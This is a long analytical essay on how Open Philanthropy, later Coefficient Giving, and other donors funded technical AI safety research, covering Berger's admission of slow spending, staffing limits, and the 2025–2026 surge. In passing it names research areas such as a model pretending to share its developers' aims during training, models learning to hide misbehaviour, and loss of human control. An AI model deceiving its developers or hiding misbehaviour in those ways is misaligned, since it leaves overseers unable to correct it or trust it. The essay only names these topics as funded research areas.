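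If most of the benchmark grants fell in 2024, they made up about half of that year's technical commitments, and the other half roughly equalled what the whole portfolio received in 2022. Nearly all the growth between those years would then have come from one narrow call. Twice the volume would have meant about $50 million in place of that call's $25 million, or an average of about $5 million for each of the ten areas. That doesn't sound like an impossible amount for a field to absorb, though Favaloro's trouble finding excellent projects is a reason for caution.

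Some of the slow work was useful. According to Berger, by March 2025 the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were using some of the new benchmarks to test whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with creating pandemics. Nobody has shown whether a larger number of quicker grants would have done as well.

Cotra also had little support. She wrote a long memo on her approach and hoped that her superiors would argue with her about it. Karnofsky, who had been her manager and liked that kind of debate, had left. The remaining leaders knew less about AI and had other priorities. She told 80,000 Hours that their attitude was roughly that she could do it her way if she wanted to. The organisation was changing a lot at the time. Only Berger and Oehlsen were on the leadership team in both March 2024 and March 2025, and for part of 2024 the team included several interim leaders.

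She tried to build a team under her but thought she was not very good at hiring or management. Her plan was still vague, so she needed people who already shared it, and they were hard to find. She was also a perfectionist about other people's work. Several colleagues spent part of their time on the benchmark call, but she thought she might have got through the grants faster alone.

By mid-2024 she felt burnt out, and in September she began a four-month sabbatical. She said her attempt to run the programme this way was "not a wild success", although she still saw a lot in the arguments for it. She is now at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, where she works on how people might lose control of them.

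### Disappointment with earlier research

Berger's other main reason is harder to check, because he doesn't say which technical grants disappointed the staff or what they had hoped for. A research grant can disappoint because the researchers did poor work or pursued a bad idea, or because the AI systems of the day were too weak to show the problem they wanted to study. In the last case, the funder should return to a good idea as soon as the systems improve.

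Berger says that better language models raised the returns on safety spending before staff noticed, which fits the case of research that came too early. The old way of choosing grants may have made staff more likely to miss the change. If a funder backs someone for being a good researcher who cares about safety, and little comes of it, the funder learns little about why. Cotra's worked-out cases could have helped, since they would have recorded what each line of research needed to succeed. Her method is hard to judge simply, because it slowed the grants but might also have corrected the belief that kept the budget low.

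At least one person at Open Philanthropy had noticed the change early. When Cotra returned to 80,000 Hours for a later interview, her interviewer went through the topics she had discussed there in 2023. They included testing whether models could act on their own, monitoring models by reading their written reasoning, and the risk that training a model not to misbehave would teach it to hide its misbehaviour. All of these later became prominent research topics. Cotra wasn't the source of all the ideas, but she was running the technical portfolio when she discussed them. Whatever Berger and the other leaders believed in 2023, they employed someone who could have told them that there was now more to study.

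Most other people also underestimated AI progress, according to Benjamin Todd (2026). In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he compared forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting political events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

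The forecasting errors were large. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

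This makes Berger's surprise at the pace of progress look ordinary, but it is a weaker defence of the grants, because Todd's 18 months began after the years that Berger seems to regret. Todd guessed too low partly because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and a funder in 2023 didn't yet face that question.

More importantly, Open Philanthropy could have seen that technical research had become more useful by noticing what researchers could already do with existing models, without correctly predicting the next three years. Even someone who expected AI progress to stop in the summer of 2023 could have concluded that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, justified many experiments. Forecasting errors of the kind Todd describes can explain why a funder felt little urgency, but not why it took so long to act on something its own programme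 lead was saying in public.

### How much of the staff shortage was a choice?

Open Philanthropy had more control over its grantmaking capacity than the 2024 reply implies, though it couldn't prevent the FTX fraud or force senior researchers to take its jobs. The amount of money each staff member handled evidently varied. Cotra noted in *New roles on my team* that technical giving was considerably larger in 2022 and 2023 than in the several years before, even though fewer full-time staff worked on it than between 2015 and 2021.

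A reader responding to the 2024 reply similarly pointed out that Open Philanthropy could in theory give away more dollars per hour of staff time. Doubling a grant to a trusted laboratory takes much less work than investigating a new laboratory, but it leads to more mistakes and more reliance on groups that already have money. In a 2026 recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Cotra, working almost alone, had moved roughly $25 million in most of 2023.

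The organisation also decided who counted as qualified. Berger blamed the difficulty of finding senior people, which is a plausible explanation for a role such as head of a technical programme. For other roles, staff disagreed about how much experience was needed. A former grantmaker had suggested about six years of work experience. The 2026 post only partly accepts this, and names four colleagues who were hired straight from university or around the time of graduate school and who all moved large sums within 18 months. But these four worked on policy, where newcomers may find proposals easier to judge than in technical research, and a team can take only a limited number of beginners before it needs more experienced managers.

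Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy for more than six years before she made her first grant. She was one of the few staff outside the technical team who thought about technical AI safety, but she kept doing research because Karnofsky wanted it. Her reports may well have justified that choice. But when Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead left in 2021, a possible successor was already on staff, and she didn't start making technical grants until the FTX emergency more than a year later. In their accounts of those years, neither she nor Berger mentions a search for a new leader in the meantime. The vacancy was probably the easiest of the mistakes described here to see at the time, since anyone at Open Philanthropy could have asked who was in charge of technical grants.

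After the budget grew, people still argued about whether funders were constrained or were choosing to spend slowly. When *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* appeared in May 2026, a commenter who had sometimes recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund could immediately name five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. The Fund hired people like him for a month or two, and they moved millions of dollars to groups that seemed good and short of money. He wondered why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same.

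The post gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. It might be looking for other donors so that it doesn't depend on one, or it might have uses for the money that would do some good but fall below the funder's bar for grants. The other two reasons come from a shortage of staff. The organisation might have found room to grow only recently, when staff didn't have time to reassess every grantee every few months, or it might still be in the queue for review.

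The author also thought the comparison with the Fund was misleading because, as far as he knew, its recommenders nearly always chose among applications that came to them. His own team expected to spend much of its new capacity on identifying gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which usually takes far more time per grant.

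## Have other donors admitted the same thing?

Other donors do not appear to have admitted this. Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn have all talked publicly about their mistakes, and Moskovitz and Tuna have said it took them years to share their advisers' worries about AI. But none of the three appears to have said that they gave too little to AI safety or increased their giving too late. The managers of two smaller sources of money, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy, do not say this in their recent public accounts either.

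### Tuna and Moskovitz were slow to be convinced

Tuna's comments about having been too slow refer to lead poisoning, a delay Berger also regretted. She told Stanford PACS in 2026 that those years can't be recovered, because lead irreversibly harms children's brains.

Later in the interview, when asked what she had changed her mind about, she talked about AI. For most of her time in philanthropy, she had cared most about global health. She was glad that colleagues were working on AI safety, but "didn't fully feel the urgency" that they did. She changed her mind because she watched AI improve year after year and trusted the colleagues who knew most about it, not because of any single argument.

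Tuna doesn't say her doubts kept the AI budget down. She says they did little harm, because she let people who understood the subject act on it early. She may be right, but she can't easily know what those people would have proposed to a donor who shared their sense of urgency.

Moskovitz was blunter about his own record in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded on 10 October 2025. He had been investing in AI since 2012, but when he first heard people worry about it, he was "dismissive" and thought it was science fiction. He assumed developers would keep a dangerous system off the internet and turn it off if something went wrong. He now finds that idea foolish, since the first thing developers do with a new system is connect it to the internet.

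He also misjudged the technology. At the time of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, he thought language models couldn't do mathematics and that scaling them up would never achieve much. He later reviewed his predictions and found that he had been "totally wrong".

But Open Philanthropy had taken up AI in 2015, so for several years Moskovitz was funding work on the dangers of a technology whose progress he greatly underestimated. He funded this work largely because of his advisers. He has written that without Karnofsky, the couple's giving would have been very different, particularly in fields such as AI that other advisers probably wouldn't have mentioned.

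One remark in the interview could relate to the pace of giving. Moskovitz said he used to get drawn into disagreements with Open Philanthropy's programme officers but had no time to argue his side. This was part of why he stepped down in 2025 as chief executive of Asana, the software company he co-founded. He didn't say what the disagreements were about. They could just as easily have been about which groups or policies to support as about how much to give.

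### "Lost valuable time and energy"

In a June 2024 forum discussion, Moskovitz made the statement that sounds most like Berger's admission. Good Ventures had just announced that it would stop funding some areas, and he spent hours answering critics. He wrote that "we have recently lost valuable time and energy via this path", that he regretted it, and that he accepted a good deal of the responsibility.

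"This path" meant relying on a single large donor. Moskovitz was answering Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports people working on AI risk. Habryka had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a project meant to let more donors distribute money to important causes. He complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged this work and declined to fund its development and running costs, which were all he had wanted it to cover, not the grants themselves. He said that after six months of delays, staff told him they weren't interested. Another participant thought the refusal was reasonable, since Tallinn was already available to fund such projects and a grant from Open Philanthropy wouldn't make the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy.

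Moskovitz agreed with Habryka on the general point. When FTX appeared, he felt that more large donors were coming, and after it collapsed he became fixated on the lack of them. If Habryka's projects had attracted other donors sooner, AI safety might have had more money by 2024, so the regret is indirectly related to total funding. But Moskovitz did not say that Good Ventures itself should have given more.

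Moskovitz's other regrets in that discussion were, if anything, that Good Ventures had taken on too much, not too little, when it was in an "expansionary mindset". He said he found it harder to spare energy for a cause when he wasn't convinced by the work. Insect welfare, for example, took little money, but he had never come to prefer it to work on chickens, cows or pigs. He had deferred to others for a long time, until it became too much.

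Moskovitz once suggested having an independent body choose the grants, but his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible, and he came to agree. In 2019, he and his wife made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but many people in the city still blamed the couple for backing Boudin.

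He came closest to addressing the scale of AI work when he said that AI safety "feels like it deserves more of those resources from us". He meant attention, energy and political influence, which he had wrongly treated as nearly unlimited because the money felt that way. He was explaining why he wanted to concentrate on AI safety in 2024, and he didn't say that he should have done so earlier.

In October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would again consider some of the work it had stopped funding, including research on whether AI systems could have moral standing. It played down the change and didn't call the earlier exit a mistake.

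### Tallinn's failed plan

Tallinn has less reason than most donors to regret a late start. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), he was a sceptic until March 2009, when he spent four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. That was six years before Open Philanthropy took up AI.

He did tell Semafor in April 2023 that "Plan A failed", but he was talking about his investments, not his donations. He had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, including DeepMind and Anthropic, hoping to displace investors who didn't care about safety and to steer the companies towards caution. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other laboratories he had backed didn't sign an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI research. He still thought Anthropic was the most careful of them, but he no longer believed that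 careful companies could keep the technology under control.

On another occasion, critics asked Tallinn why someone so worried about AI invests in it. He called the criticism fair in terms of what would happen if everyone in his position did the same. He said he was open to improving his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety, but he also argued that prominent AI founders can easily raise money without him. His giving rises and falls with his wealth, he added, so if AI advances quickly, his shares should be worth more when safety work needs the money most.

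Tallinn conceded that this argument has a practical weakness, because shares in a private company are hard to sell and so may be no help if the dangerous period comes very soon. That is a concession about speed, but it is conditional, and it isn't an admission that he should already have sold or given more.

His published accounts of his giving contain no admission either. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (Tallinn, 2020) committed him to giving from 2020 to 2024. For 2024 he owed $42 million, 20,000 times that year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reported $51 million in grants, about a fifth more than he had promised. These figures cover all his philanthropy, not only AI safety.

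When a reader asked if he had a plan for giving the rest away before AI changed everything, he said he didn't, because he was very unsure when that would happen. He added that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on".

Yet in the same discussion Tallinn called the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money "ridiculously contested", and he was trying out matching pledges to encourage applicants to look for other donors. The two remarks are compatible, because a round with a budget of some tens of millions can have far more good applicants than it can pay for, even if its donor has no idea how to spend an entire fortune well in two years. But the competition suggests that some useful projects got too little money, whether or not Tallinn thinks he should have funded them.

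In early 2025 he promised at least $10 million for that year's main round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists recommendations that add up to about $34 million. Since $10 million was only a minimum, and his budget also depends on cryptocurrency prices and on what he can sell, the larger figure should not be read as an admission that his earlier spending was too slow.

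### The smaller funds

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, and one of its managers explained why in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) without saying that they had been too slow. The managers had other work that seemed more valuable. Many of the grants that the writer found most exciting were also legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. These included grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to politics, and they took up a disproportionate amount of time. The writer had begun to avoid proposals that would be hard to process.

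This friction presumably slowed some grants and prevented others. But the writer calls it a reasonable trade for the Centre to make, and doesn't say the fund should have grown sooner. The writer also doubts that time spent assessing applications is the main obstacle to giving away billions of dollars well, and cares more about noticing important ideas that others have missed.

EA Funds, the part of the Centre that ran the fund, has replaced it with one that has a full-time team and promises to answer applicants quickly. The change doesn't necessarily mean that EA Funds thinks the old fund worked badly, because that fund deliberately relied mostly on people who spent a minority of their time on grants. Its managers thought that people who run organisations or do research all week are better judges of such work than full-time grantmakers, and the closing statement still defends this view. EA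 Funds does argue for a surge in spending on AI, but its reason is that it expects much more money to arrive soon and thinks new organisations must exist by then to use it. It describes the old fund's record as highly impactful.

Longview Philanthropy has been growing too. It directed more than $50 million in 2025 across all its work and began 2026 with six AI grantmakers. Its private Frontier AI Fund, which started in December 2024, supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Longview presents this as progress and does not say that it started late. But these descriptions are written for potential donors, and only large donors receive the reports on its private funds, so outsiders might not know if its staff had been more self-critical in those reports.

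The FTX Future Fund made grants for less than a year before it collapsed. I don't know whether any of its former staff think that it, or the funders they had worked for before, moved too slowly. In the June 2024 discussion, one participant complained that FTX's money had gone too quickly to projects that looked bad and were bad, and that this had harmed Open Philanthropy's reputation as well.

### What each donor could have changed

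Moskovitz and Tuna had the most power to change the total. They could have offered a larger budget, though in 2023 that alone wouldn't have given Ajeya Cotra the colleagues she needed to spend it. They could also have pressed Open Philanthropy to hire faster, or sent some of the money through another organisation. Moskovitz is now trying the last of these as one of the donors in the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka started in 2026 and that is expected to give away $15–25 million. Evaluators rank the projects, and each donor chooses which evaluators to follow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants had already used this method, so Moskovitz could probably have tried something similar years earlier if he had been willing to take responsibility for the results.

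Tallinn also owns the money he gives, but he would have had to sell ether or find buyers for private shares. He could have chosen a different rule for his pledge, too. If the lowest price of ether in 2024 had been twice as high, he would have owed $84 million instead of $42 million, even if researchers had no better use for the money. Such a rule keeps a donor from promising more than he can afford, but the amount doesn't depend on how much the field needs.

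The Long-Term Future Fund could spend only what other people gave it. From 2017 on, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or roughly $43,000 each. It had about $3.7 million left when it closed, around a year's worth of grants at its average rate, so it hadn't left a large reserve unspent. Its managers might have raised more money or hired full-time staff sooner, but doubling its grants would have given the field only about $4 million more a year.

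Longview Philanthropy could have hired grantmakers and looked for donors earlier, but when it advises a wealthy client, the client decides. It has more freedom with the funds it manages itself. Its public fund, the *Emerging Challenges Fund*, was small, granting a little over $3.5 million between August 2022 and 2026, when Longview decided to close it.

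## How far did spending change after the admission?

Open Philanthropy increased its commitments to technical AI safety research from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, the year of Berger's admission. Its wider AI spending doubled in 2025, and by September 2026 Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion that year.

The expansion was already under way when Berger made the admission on 6 March 2025. By then, his staff had opened the call for proposals that he offered as a remedy.

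### Which figures can be compared

The organisation has given three totals for 2024, which measure two different things. In March 2025, Berger put that year's spending on technical research at "roughly $50 million", and a year later, in his letter for Coefficient Giving, he put it at $46 million. He doesn't explain the difference, but the later figure is probably a more exact count.

The third total, $168 million, covers technical safety, security and field-building. It comes from the September 2026 post for Coefficient Giving, which Emily Oehlsen almost certainly wrote. Berger announced in March 2025 that Oehlsen was taking over the AI work, and her Coefficient Giving staff page, *Emily Oehlsen*, describes the same job. The post also launched a programme for founders, and "Emily" is the first signature on Coefficient Giving's introduction to the programme, *About Project Tailwind*.

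What the wider category includes is unclear. Oehlsen doesn't mention policy grants when she describes it, but one of her examples is a grant to Epoch AI that Muehlhauser, the head of AI governance and policy, helped recommend. Outsiders can't settle the question by adding up published grants because, as Berger explained in 2025, the public database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures.

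| Work covered | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research | $46 million | $157 million | No separate total in the September post |
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |

Figures are comparable only within a row. The wider category will have grown about sixfold from 2024 to 2026 if 2026 turns out as Oehlsen expected. Comparing the $46 million of 2024 with the $1 billion of 2026 would overstate the growth as more than twentyfold, because the $46 million covers a narrower category.

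The figures are also commitments, which can cover several years. Epoch AI's latest grant is $68 million over three years, and Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two. If a funder switches from one-year to three-year grants but gives each group the same amount per year, its commitments triple in the first year, although the groups spend no faster. Oehlsen doesn't say whether grants have become longer on average, so longer grants could explain some of the growth since 2024.

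Commitments are also uneven from month to month. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025 and about a third of what it expected to commit in 2026.

### The 2025 call for proposals

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months, and more if there were enough good applications. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which staff aimed to answer within two weeks. Staff asked for a full proposal if they wanted to know more, and tried to decide within about two months of receiving it. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million, and could pay for anything from access to commercial AI models to a new research organisation.

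The call covered 21 areas of research. Some concerned misbehaviour, such as a model pretending to share its developers' aims during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Others concerned ways to catch it, such as reading a model's internal activity. Peter Favaloro's team kept Cotra's practice of thinking research directions through in advance. They described each area in detail, marked eight as favourites and warned that three would face a high bar. But staff acknowledged that the list favoured subjects their evaluators already knew, and they did not present it as a ranking of importance.

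That was about twice as many areas as Cotra's imagined sceptic had wanted, and technical giving more than tripled that year.

Berger wrote that the call "helped" to produce this increase, but he didn't say how much of the $157 million went through it. The total came from more than 200 grants, so the average was below $800,000, but some were much larger. Smith reports that Redwood received $36 million in November 2025, far above the call's usual maximum. If Coefficient Giving counts all of that grant as technical research, it made up nearly a quarter of the year's total.

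The call was also "partly an experiment" to measure demand for funding, and staff urged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. So in early 2025, ten years after it entered the field, the largest funder of AI safety didn't know how much good research there was to fund. The 2025 results may also explain why Favaloro had found so few projects ready for funding. Many researchers seem to have had ideas but not written full proposals until a funder asked.

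### Faster decisions and larger grants

By March 2026 other teams were considering a quicker approval process like the one Favaloro's team had used for the call. That spring Oehlsen's deputy, George Rosenfeld, and a colleague, Ryan Fugate, led a project to speed up grantmaking more generally. Investigations became shorter and needed fewer approvals.

Oehlsen's example is an initial $10 million grant to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. In early 2025, an ordinary investigation alone took one to three months. Oehlsen presumably chose this case because it was fast, and she gives no typical time for the new process.

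The largest grant was also confirmed quickly, six weeks after the first conversation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution is a nonprofit that plans to use AI systems to speed up research on alignment, the problem of giving AI the aims its developers intend. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that Resolution had existed only since June when it announced the grant in July.

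Of the $160 million, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The firm part alone is more than twice what Open Philanthropy committed to all technical research in 2024. Together with Redwood's new grant, it comes to more than $178 million, which is more than the technical total for 2025. So technical commitments have probably grown again in 2026, although Oehlsen gives no separate figure for them.

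Of all the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made for catastrophic risks, more than half came in 2026. Its staff also encourage groups they trust to ask for more money, including for computing and for salaries competitive with those at AI companies. Epoch AI's new grant is more than double what it received over the previous four years, and the group is roughly tripling its capacity.

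Staff have also begun to look for people who could start new organisations. Project Tailwind, the founder programme that Oehlsen announced in September, uses talent scouts and pitch days, and pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. She thinks many people now at the leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. Another team, which Claire Zabel launched in 2025, works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The other AI teams each cover a subject and try to choose grants that would be useful whenever it arrives.

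### The increase Berger wasn't counting on

In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. He saw a conflict between giving more to existing groups and creating new ones, because both need grantmakers' time and a new organisation takes far more of it per dollar at the start. He was willing to accept slower growth in 2026 because he expected the new groups to lead to large growth in 2027 and 2028.

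By May, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving was predicting in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the organisation would move about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone in 2026. In September, Oehlsen forecast "over $1 billion", nearly three times the 2025 figure. The forecasts may not cover quite the same grants, because hers isn't explicitly limited to money from Good Ventures.

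Berger had only described a possibility, and he hoped it wouldn't happen. Still, even as chief executive, he couldn't tell in mid-March whether his organisation's AI giving would grow modestly or almost triple. The project to speed up grantmaking that spring must have freed some of the time he was worried about.

A new organisation can sometimes take a huge grant at once if it starts with an experienced team, as Resolution did. Its first researchers came from Timaeus, a research nonprofit, and the British government's AI Security Institute, including the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. Few founders can bring a whole team with them. At least one AI team did face Berger's conflict, and closed a call for proposals because its staff needed the time to recruit founders.

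### What the speed of the rise shows about the old bottleneck

Much higher spending hasn't ended the staff shortage that Berger and Favaloro described. Oehlsen writes that staff time is still her organisation's main constraint. The May post reports that hiring rounds routinely end with fewer recruits than planned, and that Coefficient Giving had just extended a deadline because too few people applied. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, warns in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that much of the new money could take years to spend because there are too few grantmakers.

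A staff shortage can't by itself explain how much an organisation gives if it is short of staff at $46 million a year for one programme and still short when its AI grants pass $1 billion. Grant size matters just as much, because a team that can complete 100 investigations a year will give $50 million if the average grant is $500,000, and $1 billion if it is $10 million. The rapid approvals of 2026 also suggest that some of the earlier delay came from the organisation's own rules, which it could have changed sooner.

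But AI wasn't the only area to grow. Oehlsen also runs biosecurity, where Berger had made no admission about slow spending. Biosecurity grants, like those in the wider AI category, more than doubled in 2025, and by September 2026 biosecurity grants had reached five times their 2024 level. Global health giving rose as well. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* describes a commitment announced on 23 July 2026. So some of the growth in AI grants probably has organisation-wide causes, such as quicker approvals and donors who want to spend faster. In 2025, however, technical research grew considerably faster than biosecurity, which fits Berger's view that the organisation had neglected technical research.

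The donors' wishes had changed. A year after leaving open whether Good Ventures should spend faster, Berger wrote that it was "eager to accelerate". Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and her colleagues try to remind themselves to "move faster to spend down our resources". That has been difficult because the fortune keeps growing. In late 2025, Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's own holdings at about $11 billion and the foundation's at $10 billion, not counting some money in other charitable accounts.

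Smith reported in September 2026 that Coefficient Giving was on track to give $2 billion across all causes that year. The figure may be higher, since Berger told him it had already given more than twice its 2025 total of over $1 billion. If the couple supply $1.8 billion a year and their $21 billion earns 5% after inflation, the money would last about 18 years. That is a little less than the shortest period staff considered after FTX collapsed for spending the catastrophic risks money.

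Coefficient Giving also has a reason to hurry that it didn't have in 2023. It expects people who became rich from AI to give away enormous sums, and it wants organisations to be ready to use them. In Asterisk's July 2026 discussion, *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger said that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response. He also warned that the estimates of future giving depended on the value of two volatile companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. On 19 November, Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*. Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

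All this makes it harder to conclude that good projects were waiting for money before 2025. A funder that decides to spend faster will normally lower its cost-effectiveness bar, so projects it would once have rejected now qualify. Oehlsen writes that her team still turns down many good proposals, but she doesn't say whether the bar for AI grants has moved. Higher pay can also raise spending without adding researchers, and Resolution says its salaries are well above the norm at nonprofits and universities.

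The technology and the field had changed as well. Resolution argues that the best AI systems have only recently become able to make real progress in theoretical research. If that is right, a group with the same plan in 2022 would have had little use for much of the computing that Resolution's grant now pays for. The number of established groups that can expand has also grown. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it would grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, with money from Coefficient Giving and several other funders.

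The 2025 increase is better evidence about the slow years than the much larger 2026 increase, because it came straight after them, before the spring 2026 reforms and most of the very large grants. AI systems improved between 2024 and 2025, and Berger thinks this made technical research more productive, so not every project funded in 2025 would have made sense a year earlier. But if even half of the $157 million committed in 2025 could have gone to equally good work in 2024, Open Philanthropy would have committed about $78 million to technical research in 2024 instead of $46 million.

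## What do critics claim beyond the admissions?

Berger has admitted that Open Philanthropy spent too little on technical research in 2024 and should have started expanding sooner. Some critics go further and say that the whole AI budget was far too small, that the trouble began long before 2020, or that the organisation chose to be understaffed. Others blame the donor, or think the money went to the wrong work. They made most of these arguments in public forum threads, and the funders' staff answered some of them.

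### A "wildly conservative" plan

Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, who works on reducing AI risk, wrote in the forum thread about Berger's March 2024 plan to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks that the plan seemed potentially "wildly conservative". Judging from recent grants, he thought Open Philanthropy had probably spent at most $150 million on AI risk in the past year, so doubling would bring it to at most $300 million. Using Bloomberg's figure for Moskovitz's wealth, he assumed that the organisation could eventually spend more than $20 billion. On those figures, it was spending less than 1% of the fortune a year on AI risk and planned to spend less than 2%.

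Many of the people who had thought hardest about the question expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at any intellectual task, within ten years. Quite a few expected it within five. Cirstea thought there were probably decent ways to spend more than $300 million a year, and suggested training programmes, independent researchers and automated safety research. He acknowledged that he might be biased because his career prospects overlapped with what Open Philanthropy funded, and asked whether he was missing something obvious.

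Cirstea's 1% is a little unfair, because the $20 billion also had to pay for global health, farm animal welfare and everything else the couple supported. Open Philanthropy gave away more than $750 million in 2023, so $150 million for AI would have been about a fifth of its giving. If AI's share of the fortune is also a fifth, or $4 billion, then $150 million is nearly 4% of that share, which is about the rate staff had chosen for catastrophic risks after FTX collapsed. Cirstea was really objecting to the decisions about how much of the fortune AI should get and how many years that share should last.

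He had raised the question years before. When staff based their calculations on spending the money over 20 to 50 years, he asked why they had no scenario in which at least the AI money ran out in five or ten. Cotra had publicly shortened her own forecast by then, and he knew of no sign that the spending plans had changed to match. If the capital earns 5% a year, a funder can use it up in ten years by spending about 13% of the starting sum annually, or in five years by spending 23%. For $4 billion, that means roughly $520 million or $920 million a year.

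Open Philanthropy replied that it lacked staff, which explained the low figure without defending it.

### From a forecast to a budget

The organisation's early forecast seems to strengthen Cirstea's case. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that number, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He gave little weight to surveys of experts, whose answers he thought were mostly off the cuff. He relied more on long technical discussions with three young researchers he knew through GiveWell and effective altruism, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

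Karnofsky wrote that without the forecast, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but not such a high priority. He didn't link the forecast to a sum of money. To work out a sum, a funder would also need to estimate how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe, how much a given grant would reduce that risk, and what the same money could do elsewhere.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of transformative AI and, if it arrives, a 10% chance that it kills everyone. Among 8 billion people, that is 80 million expected deaths. If spending $100 million removes a hundredth of the risk, it saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $125 each. If it removes only a millionth, it saves 80 lives in expectation, at $1.25 million each. One commenter in the 2024 thread estimated that GiveWell's top charities save a life for about $5,000. To match that, the $100 million would have to remove about one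 part in 4,000 of the risk.

Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth, so two funders who both accept the 10% forecast can reasonably choose very different budgets. Counting the lives of future generations makes the case for spending on AI safety far stronger, but a funder can accept the forecast without counting them. In 2016 Karnofsky thought a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, because he expected people to take precautions.

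A funder must also decide whether to spend now or invest and spend later. Cook and Corlouer (2022) modeled this choice in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% at the time.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another model, in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI is likely to come soon. In it, a funder spends nothing on research while AGI is very unlikely within the decade, then about 3% a year as the expected date approaches. The article includes a warning that the model isn't correct. Cook and Corlouer cite older literature on the "patient philanthropist", with arguments for investing now in order to spend more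 later.

These results differ mainly because their assumptions differ, so a critic can't simply point to "the optimal rate". In most cases, Cook and Corlouer's best schedule did only 5% to 15% better than spending just the interest. If they are right, funders were making a real mistake, but it didn't waste most of the money's value.

Berger has conceded the part of Cirstea's charge about technical research in 2024. He hasn't said that the whole AI budget was too small given what the organisation believed. But in 2025 the wider AI total reached $351 million, even without a separate count of policy grants, so Cirstea was right that Open Philanthropy could soon find more than $300 million worth of grants it wanted to make.

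### The years before 2020

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks Open Philanthropy went wrong much earlier. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he argued that it had put dangerous AI too far in the future and the chance of disaster too low, and that these beliefs "were in control of funding" until ChatGPT appeared. His examples were Cotra's 2020 report, which put the median date for AGI about 30 years away, and a report by Joe Carlsmith that estimated the risk at around 5%. He called himself an outsider and invited people with inside knowledge to prove him wrong by showing that anyone who expected AGI sooner and thought the risk was higher had controlled substantial amounts of money.

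He didn't count the 10% forecast from 2016 as evidence. He compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship telling everyone that the ship has a 10% chance of going down within the week.

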